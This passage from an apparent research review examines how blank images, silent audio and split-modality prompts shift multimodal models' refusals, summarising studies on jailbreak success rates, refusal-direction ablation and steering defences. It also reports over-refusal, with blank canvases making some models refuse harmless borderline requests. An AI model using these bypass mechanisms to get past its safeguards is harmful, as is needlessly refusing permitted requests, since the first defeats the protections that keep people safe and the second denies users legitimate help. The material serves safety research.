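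Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five models. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where lower is better in the first four rows and higher is better in the last three:

| Test | Without ShiftDC | With ShiftDC |
|---|---:|---:|
| MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | 45.4% | 38.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, images of text | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both combined | 70.5% | 43.6% |
| FigStep, images of text | 62.4% | 8.5% |
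| MME, visual perception | 1507.4 | 1507.4 |
| MME, reasoning about images | 355.7 | 356.2 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 30.4 |

ShiftDC barely reduced the models' usefulness. The largest drop in any model's MM-Vet score was 1.2 points, for Qwen-VL. Rates on MM-SafetyBench remain high after the correction partly because the models rarely refuse even plain text on five of its 13 topics, such as financial advice and political lobbying. On illegal activity, the rate for images of text fell from 70.3% to 6.4%.

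The researchers counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. An irrelevant answer would therefore count as harmful, whereas Llama Guard would probably have counted it as safe in the Monash experiment. The researchers' method measures refusal more directly than Llama Guard does, but it can't distinguish a confused model from a compliant one.

### Whether an image makes a request look safer

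Zou and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to "safety perception distortion". In their account, adding an image moves the model's hidden state towards the harmless side, so the model treats a harmful request as safe and does not refuse it.

They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the middle layers, these were about 90% accurate on text-only prompts. On prompts with images, their accuracy fell to about 60%, and they labelled about 70% of the harmful prompts as safe. The shift caused by the image was also more closely aligned with s when the model answered than when it refused. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones.

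However, the harmful prompts with images came from MM-SafetyBench, where the typed text is innocuous and the harmful content is in the picture. The model can tell that a request such as "How to make this product?" is harmful only if it recognises that the picture shows a bomb. If it doesn't, its hidden state will resemble that for a harmless request, even if images have no general effect on how it judges requests. This can't happen when the typed request contains all the harmful content and the image is blank.

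The researchers included a condition that paired harmful text with a blank image. They report that the blank image moved hidden states towards the harmless side and that its attack success rate was above zero. But the models sometimes answered harmful text without any image, so a rate above zero doesn't show that the blank image reduced refusals. The evidence for a reduction comes from the five-input comparison.

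Wei and colleagues dispute the explanation itself, concluding that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. They compared harmless prompts, harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered, all with images. The typed text of the harmful prompts was clearly harmful. Classifiers could separate the three groups almost perfectly in the model's middle and late layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality.

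The warnings are weaker evidence than the classifiers, because the model may detect the danger only after it has begun to answer. The classifiers may also have detected differences in subject between the harmless and harmful test sets. Still, this explanation fits typed harmful requests better, and it agrees with evidence that text models can represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions.

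Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the safety direction with the difference between harmful prompts the model answered and those it refused. Removing the image's shift along this direction lowered LLaVA-7B's attack success rate on HADES from 77.3% to 12.2%, while ShiftDC lowered it only to 67.2%. Adding the direction turned between 67.7% and 80.1% of refusals into harmful answers. The component that best controls refusal therefore seems to differ from the one that represents how harmless a request looks.

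### Adding a vector that favours refusal

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation Revision*, took a different approach. Instead of calculating what an image had changed, they added a fixed vector that pushes the model towards safe responses. In the simpler version, the output of a chosen layer becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

where r is the vector and α its strength. A more precise version edits only some of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions.

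To calculate the vector, the researchers took 200 harmful requests with images and gave each one a safe response and an unsafe response. They recorded the hidden states at the end of each and used the difference between the two averages. The best version for LLaVA-7B edited 70% of the attention heads in layer 19:

| Test of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original model | With the vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| SafeBench, attack success rate | 70.00% | 22.48% |
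| Harmful text with safe images, attack success rate | 55.40% | 20.47% |
| Requests about unsafe images, attack success rate | 68.30% | 23.06% |
| MM-SafetyBench, attack success rate | 76.54% | 23.10% |
| ScienceQA, accuracy | 70.78% | 63.68% |
| GQA (visual questions), accuracy | 75.22% | 75.03% |

The second row is the closest match to an uninformative audio clip, because its harmful content is in the text and its image is harmless. Across the three models in the main comparison, attack success rates fell by an average of 34 to 53 percentage points, depending on the test, and ScienceQA accuracy fell by 7.72 points. The researchers scored safety with Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic language, which may miss harmful instructions in a polite tone.

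Vectors from safe and unsafe responses to text-only requests had less effect. On SafeBench, the best text-only vector lowered LLaVA-7B's rate to 41.19%, compared with 22.48% for the best vector from requests with images. If images only shifted the state and left the refusal mechanism unchanged, a text-based vector should have worked about as well. However, the text examples came from a different dataset, so the gap may not be due to images alone.

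### What restored refusals can prove

These interventions show that researchers can control refusal by changing part of the hidden state, but not that an image weakens refusal only by changing that part. Internal Activation Revision, for example, restores many refusals with a vector that doesn't measure the effect of adding an image. Arditi and colleagues likewise made text models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, although nothing had disrupted refusal in those models.

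A correction can restore refusal without identifying the full cause of its loss. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 3, and a harmful request scores 6 without an image. Adding an image lowers the score by 2 through the safety direction and by another 2 in some other way, such as drawing attention away from the harmful words. The score is now 2, so the model answers. Reversing either effect alone raises the score to 4, and the model refuses again. Either correction would therefore appear to identify the cause, although the model stopped refusing only because both effects occurred together.

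To check for this, researchers could add just the safety part of an image's shift to a text-only request that the model refuses, and see whether the model answers. They could also take a prompt with an image and remove the rest of the shift, leaving only the safety part. If refusals then returned, the rest of the shift must matter too. Removing a component of the same size in a random direction would show whether any large edit has a similar effect. Zou and colleagues varied the layers they corrected but don't report trying other directions.

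Wei and colleagues came closest to the first of these checks when they turned refusals into harmful answers. Their experiment shows that moving along their direction can be enough to make a model comply. But the prompts already contained images with related pictures and text, so it doesn't show that a blank image moves a typed request far enough in that direction.

Yang, Stice and colleagues tested the idea by changing how a model is trained to process images instead of editing its hidden states afterwards. They trained LLaVA's connector with an extra penalty for the distance between image vectors and text vectors. In the standard model, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. The penalty brought image and text vectors much closer together and lowered the average unsafe rate from 50.4% to 44.8%.

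This is evidence that the distance between images and text helps cause unsafe responses, but the improvement closed only about 15% of the gap to the original text model's rate of 12.4%. The penalty had a larger effect in MiniGPT-4, reducing the unsafe response rate from 54.4% to 30.1%. These tests used pictures with content, so the remaining unsafe responses may be partly due to what the images showed. They could also be due to the effects of multimodal training on the language model.

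### From images to audio

In both LLaVA and the audio models, an encoder and a connector feed a text backbone. LLaVA and SALMONN both use Vicuna as that backbone. If unfamiliar vectors in the input can weaken the refusals that Vicuna learned from text, there is no obvious reason those vectors must come from an image.

ShiftDC would also be easier to apply to a silent clip than to a picture. Silence contains nothing to describe, so researchers could skip the caption and subtract the state for the same request without audio. Removing the part of this difference along the refusal direction would test the explanation that Yang and colleagues at Monash proposed, though the same limits on what a restored refusal can prove would apply.

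But the size of the effect may not carry over to audio. The largest increase in the Monash experiment, which allowed up to five chances to answer each question harmfully, was about 33 percentage points, compared with 55 for a blank image in LLaVA-7B. The effect isn't universal even among vision-language models, since work from 2026 found that a blank image makes some of them refuse more often.

Audio and images may affect refusal differently because they take up different numbers of positions in the prompt. LLaVA uses 576 positions for an image, even a blank one. Qwen2-Audio would need 23 seconds of sound to fill as many, and the longest clips in the Monash experiment took up 350. SALMONN uses far fewer. If refusal weakens as more unfamiliar vectors enter the prompt, a short clip should weaken it less than an image does. Researchers can test this in Qwen2-Audio by making the silence longer,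 which increases the number of positions.

The encoders' training data also differed. Whisper's included some silence, whereas CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and probably few of those pictures were blank. A silent clip may therefore be closer to Whisper's training data than a blank image is to CLIP's. The backbone may still be unable to interpret the resulting vectors, since the connector may have been trained on little silence.

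Finally, the models differ in how often their training paired an attachment with a typed question. LLaVA's instruction training taught it to answer typed instructions that came with images, so an image may have become a cue to respond helpfully. SALMONN's training included many questions about audio, but also a large amount of transcription and captioning, so a clip might be a weaker cue to answer an unrelated typed question. But if unrelated typed questions rarely appeared with audio in training, the combination would be less familiar, which under the Monash explanation should make refusal less reliable.

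## A blank canvas that raises refusal in some models and lowers it in others

Some newer vision-language models refuse more often when a blank image accompanies a request, whereas earlier studies found that LLaVA refused less often. Haoyu Zhang, Yi Feng and colleagues reported the increase in refusals in September 2026 in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, which covers four commercial models and seven open ones. In two of the open models, a blank image greatly increased harmful answers.

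### Pairing each request with itself

The researchers sent each request to a model twice, once alone and once with a blank canvas, usually plain white. All requests in a condition used the same image file, so the image contained no information about any particular request. They ran both versions in the same job because the models' answers varied between runs even at temperature 0.

The main tests used three sets of 100 requests: neutral ones (ordinary instructions), borderline but harmless ones, and harmful ones. The borderline and harmful requests came from the OR-Bench benchmark. GPT-5 mini judged whether the model had refused a harmless request or given a harmful answer to a harmful one.

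The researchers used McNemar's exact test, which considers only the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose *b* requests changed from answered to refused and *c* changed the other way. If the canvas had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

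with a maximum of 1. In one test of Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 borderline requests changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. This gives p = 2 × (1/2)³², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Changes in both directions

Each cell gives the percentage without the canvas and then with it. A dash means that the researchers report no result:

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
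|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | – | 72 → 80 | 2 → 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 4 → 13 | – |
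| Pixtral-12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

The blank canvas clearly raised refusals of borderline requests in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-VL-8B. It had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B or InternVL3-8B. Gemma-3-12B's nine-point rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

OR-Bench sorts its requests by topic, so the borderline sample, which was the first 100, covered only deception and harassment. The researchers repeated the test on three of the commercial models with 300 requests spread over ten topics, and the effect was slightly larger. The refusal rate rose by 52.3 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36.3 in GPT-4o mini and 34.7 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In Claude, 158 requests changed from answered to refused and one changed the other way.

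Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B became much less safe with the canvas. LLaVA's answers to 39 of the 100 harmful requests changed from harmless to harmful, and none changed the other way. The researchers chose LLaVA because Wei and colleagues had reported that a blank image raised its attack success rate on HADES by 28.13%, and they credit Wei and colleagues with predicting the direction of the change.

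Random changes in the models' decisions can't explain these results. If the canvas reversed decisions at random, LLaVA's refusal rate could rise from 37% to at most 63%, even if every decision flipped, but it reached 76%. Pixtral's rate could reach at most 52%, but it rose to 81%. Qwen3-VL-8B already refused 53% of borderline requests, so random flips would have lowered its rate slightly, but it rose to 82%.

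A canvas might also mislead the judge by changing the style of the answers. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore some of the stored responses. With the new scores, Claude's increase on the 300 borderline requests was 57.0 points, and Pixtral's increase on harmful requests was 30 points instead of 33.

A higher attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals, though. The researchers describe a phishing request that, when sent alone, got a warning about illegality and then an answer. With the canvas, the response began with "Here is a detailed guide". The canvas may therefore have turned some hedged answers into fuller ones. Wei and colleagues took warnings in harmful answers as a sign that the model still recognised the harm, but they studied pictures related to the request. Their evidence may not apply to blank images if those often remove the warnings.

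The canvas may have opposite effects within one model. Qwen3-VL-8B answered so few of the harmful requests in OR-Bench that the canvas could hardly reduce the number, so the researchers tested the model on 100 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, in four forms. The canvas lowered the attack success rate from 17% to 7% for plain requests and from 52% to 40% for requests disguised as set theory. The fall from 51% to 46% for requests disguised as formal logic was not significant. For requests disguised as computer code, the rate rose from 63% to 73%, just short of significance (p = 0.052).

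In all ten cases where the canvas made the response to a plain request safer, the model had originally refused in its first sentence and then given the harmful content anyway. With the canvas, it kept to the refusal.

### Length, wording and other possible causes

An image adds many positions to a prompt, so a model might refuse more just because the input is longer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, canvases of three sizes take up 64, 256 and 2,304 positions. The researchers compared them with a neutral filler sentence repeated 3, 13 or 110 times, without any mention of images or files:

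| Tokens added to the request | Borderline requests refused with filler text | With a blank canvas |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 54% | 54% |
| About 64 | 47% | 73% |
| About 260 | 50% | 76% |
| About 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

This rules out length alone as the cause in this model, but unfamiliarity could still be the cause, because the filler is the kind of ordinary text the model has seen many times. The smallest canvas produced 19 of the 32 points, and making the image 36 times as long added only 13 more.

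The researchers also tested whether the model was reacting to words about an image. They wrote a system message, an instruction developers place before the user's request, that mentioned an image but was true whether or not there was one. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51% of borderline requests sent alone, 59% with the message, 81% with the canvas and 79% with both. With the message present, adding the canvas still raised refusals by 20 points, and all 20 responses that changed became refusals. The mention therefore can't account for the whole effect, although it may have a small effect of its own.

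Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to wording instead. A canvas alone had no effect on it, but a canvas with an instruction to ignore the image raised its refusals of borderline requests from 15% to 47%. The researchers then tested system messages without any image:

| System message | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---:|
| None | 14% |
| An instruction to respond to the text of the request | 24% |
| The same instruction, plus a statement that any attached file is a placeholder with no information | 40% |
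| The same, with "image" in place of "file" | 39% |

This model refused more often even when the prompt contained neither an image nor the word "image". Zhang and colleagues conclude that it responds to being told that an attachment exists. But they didn't test an equally odd statement about something else, so the model may have reacted to how odd the message was. The first instruction raised refusals by ten points without mentioning an attachment.

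In the other three commercial models, by contrast, the instruction to ignore the image reduced the effect of the canvas, from 54 to 42 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 30 to 23 in GPT-4o mini and from 23 to 17 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers conclude that roughly three-quarters of the effect survives, so the instruction is not a reliable remedy. However, if the instruction itself makes these models more cautious, as it does Gemini 2.5 Flash, it may have weakened the effect of the image more than these figures suggest. Testing the instruction without an image would show whether it makes them more cautious.

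The researchers also varied the image. If a model responded only to the presence of an attachment, its refusal rate should be the same for all uninformative images. GPT-4o mini's rate was nearly constant, staying within a range of eight percentage points across ten images of different colours, sizes and content. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black canvas than with a white one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 28 points more often with a picture of a typed caption about a landscape than with a blank canvas of the same size. The presence of an attachment therefore can't fully explain how these two models responded.

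Finally, a filter run by the company hosting the model might have produced the extra refusals. The researchers tested Gemma-3-12B with the same weights through Amazon's cloud and on their own computers. Refusals rose from 6% to 13% on Amazon's cloud and from 5% to 12% on their own computers. This rules out a large effect of hosting for Gemma, but Gemma's response to the canvas was small. Qwen3-VL-8B provides stronger evidence that the extra refusals don't require a filter, because the researchers ran it themselves without one. Filters may still contribute to the results for the commercial models.

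These controls leave formatting as a partial explanation. The markers around an image are the same for small and large canvases, so they can't explain why larger canvases had a stronger effect in Qwen3-VL-8B. They could explain some of the 19-point rise with the smallest canvas.

### Attachment as a cue for refusal

Zhang and colleagues argue that some models treat an attachment as a cue for refusal. The cue lowers the model's threshold for refusing, so it mainly affects requests near that threshold. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered almost all neutral requests but refused most borderline ones.

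A model might learn such a cue if its safety training contained many refusals of requests with images, though the researchers can't confirm this from outside the models. The response can appear suddenly from one release to the next within a model family. The canvas raised the refusal rate for borderline requests by 8 percentage points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 28 in Qwen3-VL-8B. But each release changed the image encoder and general training data as well as the safety training, and Qwen2-VL-7B already refused 72% of these requests without an image.

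The researchers also consider whether greater caution could be a reasonable response to risk, since people may attach images more often in sensitive situations. They can't measure this correlation, but they argue that a sensible policy based on it should not depend on the colour or size of a blank canvas.

This argument is strongest for the black and white canvases. It is weaker for the picture of a caption, because some attacks hide harmful instructions in images of text. A model could reasonably be more careful with any image that contains text, even if the text only describes a landscape. A model might also have learned a real correlation but apply it inconsistently. The controls therefore show that the response is poorly calibrated, but not that attachments carry no information about risk.

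Even a real correlation might not justify the cost. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, a prevented harmful answer would need to be worth at least this many unnecessary refusals:

$$k^* = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{rise in refusals of harmless requests}}{\text{fall in harmful answers}}$$

With the blank canvas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of borderline harmless requests rose by 51 percentage points, and its harmful answers fell by 18. If 1% of requests were harmful (π = 0.01), the canvas would cause about 280 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. This calculation treats all harmless requests as borderline, so it overstates unnecessary refusals in ordinary use, where most requests are neutral. If attachments were more strongly correlated with risk, π would be higher and the ratio lower.

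### Whether one kind of shift could produce both signs

A shift in hidden states could make one model refuse more and another refuse less. Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 4, and a neutral request scores 1, a borderline one 3 and a harmful one 5. If a blank image adds 1.5 to every score, the model begins to refuse the borderline request. If the image subtracts 1.5, the harmful request falls to 3.5 and the model answers it. The model answers the neutral request in both cases because its score stays below 4.

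A blank canvas seems to raise refusal in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lower it in LLaVA. An activation shift could explain both effects if it points towards refusal in one model and away from it in the other.

Zou and colleagues provide some evidence that changes to the input can move a model either way along such a direction. Defensive prompts, which tell the model to check a request carefully, moved hidden states towards the harmful side for both safe and unsafe requests, while blank images moved them the other way. They use this result to explain why defensive prompts make models refuse harmless requests. But they didn't find a blank image that moved a model towards refusal. Researchers could look for one in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose weights are public. The shift caused by a blank image should point towards refusal in that model and away from it in Pixtral-12B, and should have almost no component in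 either direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Such a result would show how the canvas changes refusal, but not why the shift goes in that direction. Yang and colleagues attribute the shift seen with audio to unfamiliar inputs, which implies only that safety behaviour will become hard to predict. That explanation fits a rise or a fall in refusal, but it also fits almost any other result, so the reversal gives it little support.

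Several details don't fit well with the idea that unfamiliar input causes these changes. If unfamiliar input made behaviour unpredictable, responses to some requests should become safer and others less safe, but nearly all the changes within each affected model went the same way. Drawings are presumably more common in training data than blank canvases, yet in Claude Sonnet 4.6 three line drawings raised refusals by an average of about 24 points more than a blank canvas of the same size. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more cautious after a sentence of ordinary English, which is a familiar kind of input.

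Wei and colleagues gave LLaVA related harmful pictures covered with increasing amounts of noise. Pure noise moved the model least along their direction from refusal to harmful answers, although it is probably the least familiar of these images. The clearer pictures also showed more harmful content, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

A learned cue can explain both the increase and the decrease in refusals more directly. If LLaVA learned to treat an image as a cue to answer, a model that saw many refusals alongside images may have learned the opposite. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same images and the same refusals of harmful requests, but pair the refusals with images in only one copy's data. Both copies would get the same amount of safety training, so if a blank canvas raised refusals in the copy trained with the pairs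 and lowered them in the other, the pairing would be the likely cause.

Added audio may also raise attack success in some models and lower it in others. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) reports two changes in attack success for each model when machine noise accompanies spoken harmful requests: +20.3% and +5.9% for SALMONN-7B, and −6.1% and −1.3% for Qwen2-Audio. The decreases may only mean that the noise made the speech harder to understand.

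### The same controls for audio

An audio experiment could use the same paired design with a typed request. In Qwen2-Audio, five seconds of silence takes up 125 positions, which sets the length of the filler text:

| Condition | Added to the typed request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No clip | Nothing | Gives the model's normal behaviour |
| Silent clip | Five seconds of silence | Measures the full effect of attaching silence |
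| Text of equal length | 125 tokens of neutral filler | Tests for an effect of length alone |
| Mention with no clip | A system message that mentions audio | Tests for an effect of the wording |
| Mention with a silent clip | The same message and five seconds of silence | Measures the effect of the clip while the wording stays the same |
| Markers only | The "Audio 1:" label and markers, without audio vectors | Tests for an effect of formatting |

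The system message should be true whether or not a clip is attached, and researchers should compare it with one that doesn't mention audio. If silence led to more harmful answers but the filler, system message and markers did not, the audio vectors would be the likely cause. If the markers alone had the same effect as silence, the audio vectors would not be needed to explain it.

The experiment should also include borderline and neutral requests, to measure unnecessary refusals. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests for these in audio models, but its requests are spoken and the background sound reveals why they are harmless. It therefore can't substitute for a test that pairs typed borderline requests with silent audio.

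A sample of 100 requests may be too small to detect an effect of audio. Suppose a silent clip changes 10% of outcomes, and four out of five of those changes are towards harmful answers, a net rise of six percentage points. With 100 requests, eight outcomes would change towards harmful answers and two away from them, which gives p = 0.11. With the 350 questions from the Monash experiment, the counts would be 28 and 7, and p would be about 0.0005.

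Published audio studies include only some of the four basic conditions:

| Study | No clip | Silent clip | Text of equal length | Mention of audio with no clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, in wording that also asked for detailed steps |
| Gupta and colleagues | Only to select prompts that the model declined | Only as a starting point for optimisation | No | No |
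| Peng and colleagues | Not for the models that received silence | Yes | No | No |
| Li and colleagues, on harmless questions | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, in an instruction to focus on useful text or audio |

None of these studies can separate the effect of audio from the effect of a longer prompt. Yang and colleagues' wording about audio increased harmful answers, whereas a sentence about an attached file made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more. Mentioning an attachment may therefore also raise or lower refusal, so an audio experiment needs to measure the effect of that text in the same model that receives the clip.

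## Where refusal depends on the backbone in audio models

The controls in the previous section would show whether silent audio changes refusal, but not where in the model the change happens. Several research groups have looked for refusal inside audio models by editing hidden states or retraining the language model. Their main tests use harmful requests that are spoken, or split between text and another kind of input. These tests are therefore only indirect evidence about a typed request with a silent clip, but they suggest how to test one.

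### Removing one direction at one layer

Foo and Lee asked whether an audio model's refusals depend on its audio front end or on the language model inside it. They used 588 pairs of prompts in synthetic speech, each with a harmful request and a harmless question on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. They fitted refusal directions on some categories of harm and measured the effects on four others.

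Their measure relies on the first words of an answer. Refusals usually begin with words such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". If R and C are fixed lists of these two kinds of opening, and z is the score the model gives each possible first token, the refusal margin is

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)}$$

The refusal margin is the natural logarithm of the odds of a refusal opening against a compliant one. For harmful requests in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the margin averaged 6.85. At that value, the refusal openings together are about 940 times as probable as the compliant ones.

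Foo and Lee then removed the refusal direction, a step known as ablation. They subtracted the part of each hidden state that lies along the direction and stretched the result back to its original length. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the harmful average (5, 4) scores 6.2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting that part leaves (1.28, −0.96), and stretching it gives about (5.12, −3.84), which scores zero. They edited one layer at a time, at every position in the prompt:

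| Where they removed the direction in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---:|
| Connector | −0.013 |
| Connector, 16 directions at once | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 of 28 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 16, removing the direction lowered the average margin of refusals over compliant openings from 6.85 to −0.25, making compliant openings slightly more probable. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. Restoring each prompt's original score along the direction recovered 95% of the lost margin. Adding the direction to harmless prompts raised their margin by 7.24.

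When the model processed speech, removing a direction fitted on typed versions of the prompts had 0.99 times the effect of removing the one fitted on speech. The reverse transfer, from speech to text, was weaker, at 0.73. This suggests that refusing typed and spoken requests depends on much of the same mechanism in the backbone. A direction fitted on text should therefore be a reasonable starting point for measuring the effect of a silent clip.

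Audio vectors can still matter despite the result for the connector, since setting the whole encoder output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test of 16 clips. That test doesn't show how a silent clip would affect refusal, because the zeros removed the spoken request. When the request is typed, the harmful words never pass through the connector, so a silent clip can affect refusal only by changing how the backbone processes those words.

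At layer 8, scores along the direction separated harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly, yet removing the direction barely changed the margin. A classifier or a plot of one layer can therefore mislead, because a clip could blur the two groups without weakening refusal, or weaken refusal without blurring them.

### How far the result depends on the prompts and the model

Part of the −7.10 change comes from how Foo and Lee worded the prompts. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless questions came from a fixed set of templates, so the direction also captured this difference in wording. When they refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, removing it at layer 16 changed the margin by only −1.79. That would reduce a margin of 6.85 to 5.06, leaving refusal openings about 160 times as probable as compliant ones.

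Their controls make this smaller effect harder to interpret. They fitted directions between two groups of harmless prompts, which should have little to do with refusal. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the largest case, slightly more than removing the refitted refusal direction did. The evidence for where the effect occurs is stronger than the evidence for its size, because the refitted direction had far more effect at layer 16 than at layer 8, where it changed the margin by −0.03.

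The evidence for transfer from text to speech has a similar weakness, because both directions came from the same templated pairs and so share wording. Foo and Lee partly addressed this by rewording 47 of the spoken requests. The direction kept 75% of its effect, so some of the transfer doesn't depend on shared wording.

They repeated the experiment on four other models. In each one, layers in the middle or later part of the backbone had much larger effects than the audio interface. However, the written answers did not always follow the margin:

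| Model | Harmful requests refused before ablation | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with higher margins, which would stay above zero after subtracting the changes. This may explain why they kept refusing, although the margins and the changes come from separate runs. A model can also open with a compliant word and then decline, so an experiment that measured only the first token could find a large effect of silence even if the model's answers remained safe.

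### Steering vectors that increased harmful answers

Lin, Li and colleagues seem to contradict this account in *SARSteer* (2026). They tried to make audio models safer by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model generates its answer. Vectors calculated from spoken requests often made the models less safe. The team concluded that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering and that the refusal signal should come from text.

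They used spoken versions of the FigStep questions from the Monash experiment and had a language model write a harmless counterpart for each. "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" They calculated two vectors from 100 pairs and tested them on the other 250 harmful questions. One vector was the average state for harmless questions minus the average for harmful ones. The other was the average for harmful questions the model refused minus the average for those it answered.

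SARSteer itself uses a different comparison. Lin and colleagues kept the harmful speech unchanged and added the sentence "I cannot assist with that." to the typed part of the prompt. They subtracted the model's state without this sentence from its state with it, which gave a vector that favours refusal. To limit unnecessary refusals, they then removed the parts of the vector along the ten main directions in which harmless requests vary.

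Foo and Lee also studied Qwen2.5-Omni, so its results allow the closest comparison. The refusal rates for harmful questions below follow from the balanced scores that Lin and colleagues report:

| Vector added to Qwen2.5-Omni | Responses judged harmful | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmless minus harmful speech | 58.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
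| Refused minus answered speech | 52.3% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| SARSteer | 31.2% | 61.2% | 0.8% |

The first vector probably failed because of its sign. Foo and Lee's refusal direction is harmful minus harmless, and adding it makes refusal more likely. Lin and colleagues added a vector pointing the other way, which should remove refusals, and the model almost stopped refusing. They intended to move harmful questions towards the safe ones, but models normally answer safe questions.

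The sign can't explain why the second vector failed, since that vector should point towards refusal. It raised the share of harmful responses from 51.6% to 90.8% in Qwen2-Audio, but lowered it from 34.0% to 26.8% in Voxtral-Mini. The refused questions may have differed from the answered ones in subject as well as outcome, in which case the vector would have captured both differences. Lin and colleagues also added their vectors at every token of the answer, while Foo and Lee edited one layer and measured the first token. A vector that makes the first word of a refusal more likely may not have the same effect on the rest of the answer.

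Lin and colleagues base another explanation on t-SNE plots of Qwen2-Audio. Harmful and harmless typed questions overlapped in early layers and separated later, but spoken ones were separate in every layer. Lin and colleagues argue that this leaves no usable path from one group to the other. But Foo and Lee's spoken prompts were also easy to separate in early layers, and the direction fitted on them still controlled the refusal margin later in the backbone. The two studies conflict over whether speech can supply a usable refusal direction, and Foo and Lee have more direct evidence, at least for the first token in Qwen2.5-Omni. Both studies found that editing the backbone can change refusal while the model processes speech.

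SARSteer would be a poor tool for studying how a silent clip affects a model. Its vector measures the effect of adding a written refusal, so it could make a model refuse again without reversing any change the audio caused. It also doesn't always work by increasing refusals. In Voxtral-Mini, the share of harmful responses fell from 34.0% to 30.0%, but refusals of harmful questions also fell, from 43.2% to 39.2%.

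The starting rates also depend on how researchers score the answers. Lin and colleagues counted 42.0% of Qwen2.5-Omni's responses as harmful, while Yang and colleagues counted 10.0% for spoken questions from the same source. The two studies used different judges and voices, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them.

### Mixed inputs and indirect effects on refusal

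A typed request with a silent clip is a mixed input, and some mixed inputs weaken the refusal signal. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, first calculated separate refusal directions for typed and spoken requests in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.974 and almost equal lengths. They then scored each prompt on a scale where the average harmless typed prompt is 0 and the average harmful one is 1:

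$$p(x) = \frac{(h(x) - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The vector v is the text refusal direction before scaling. Requests in a single form, such as all text or all speech, scored above 0.9 after layer 16. Wang and colleagues split other requests across forms, for example by typing "How can I make the thing in the image?" and putting the word "bomb" in the picture. These split requests reached about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped sharply and settled near 0.7. The refusal rate was about 97% for single-form requests and below 80% for split ones.

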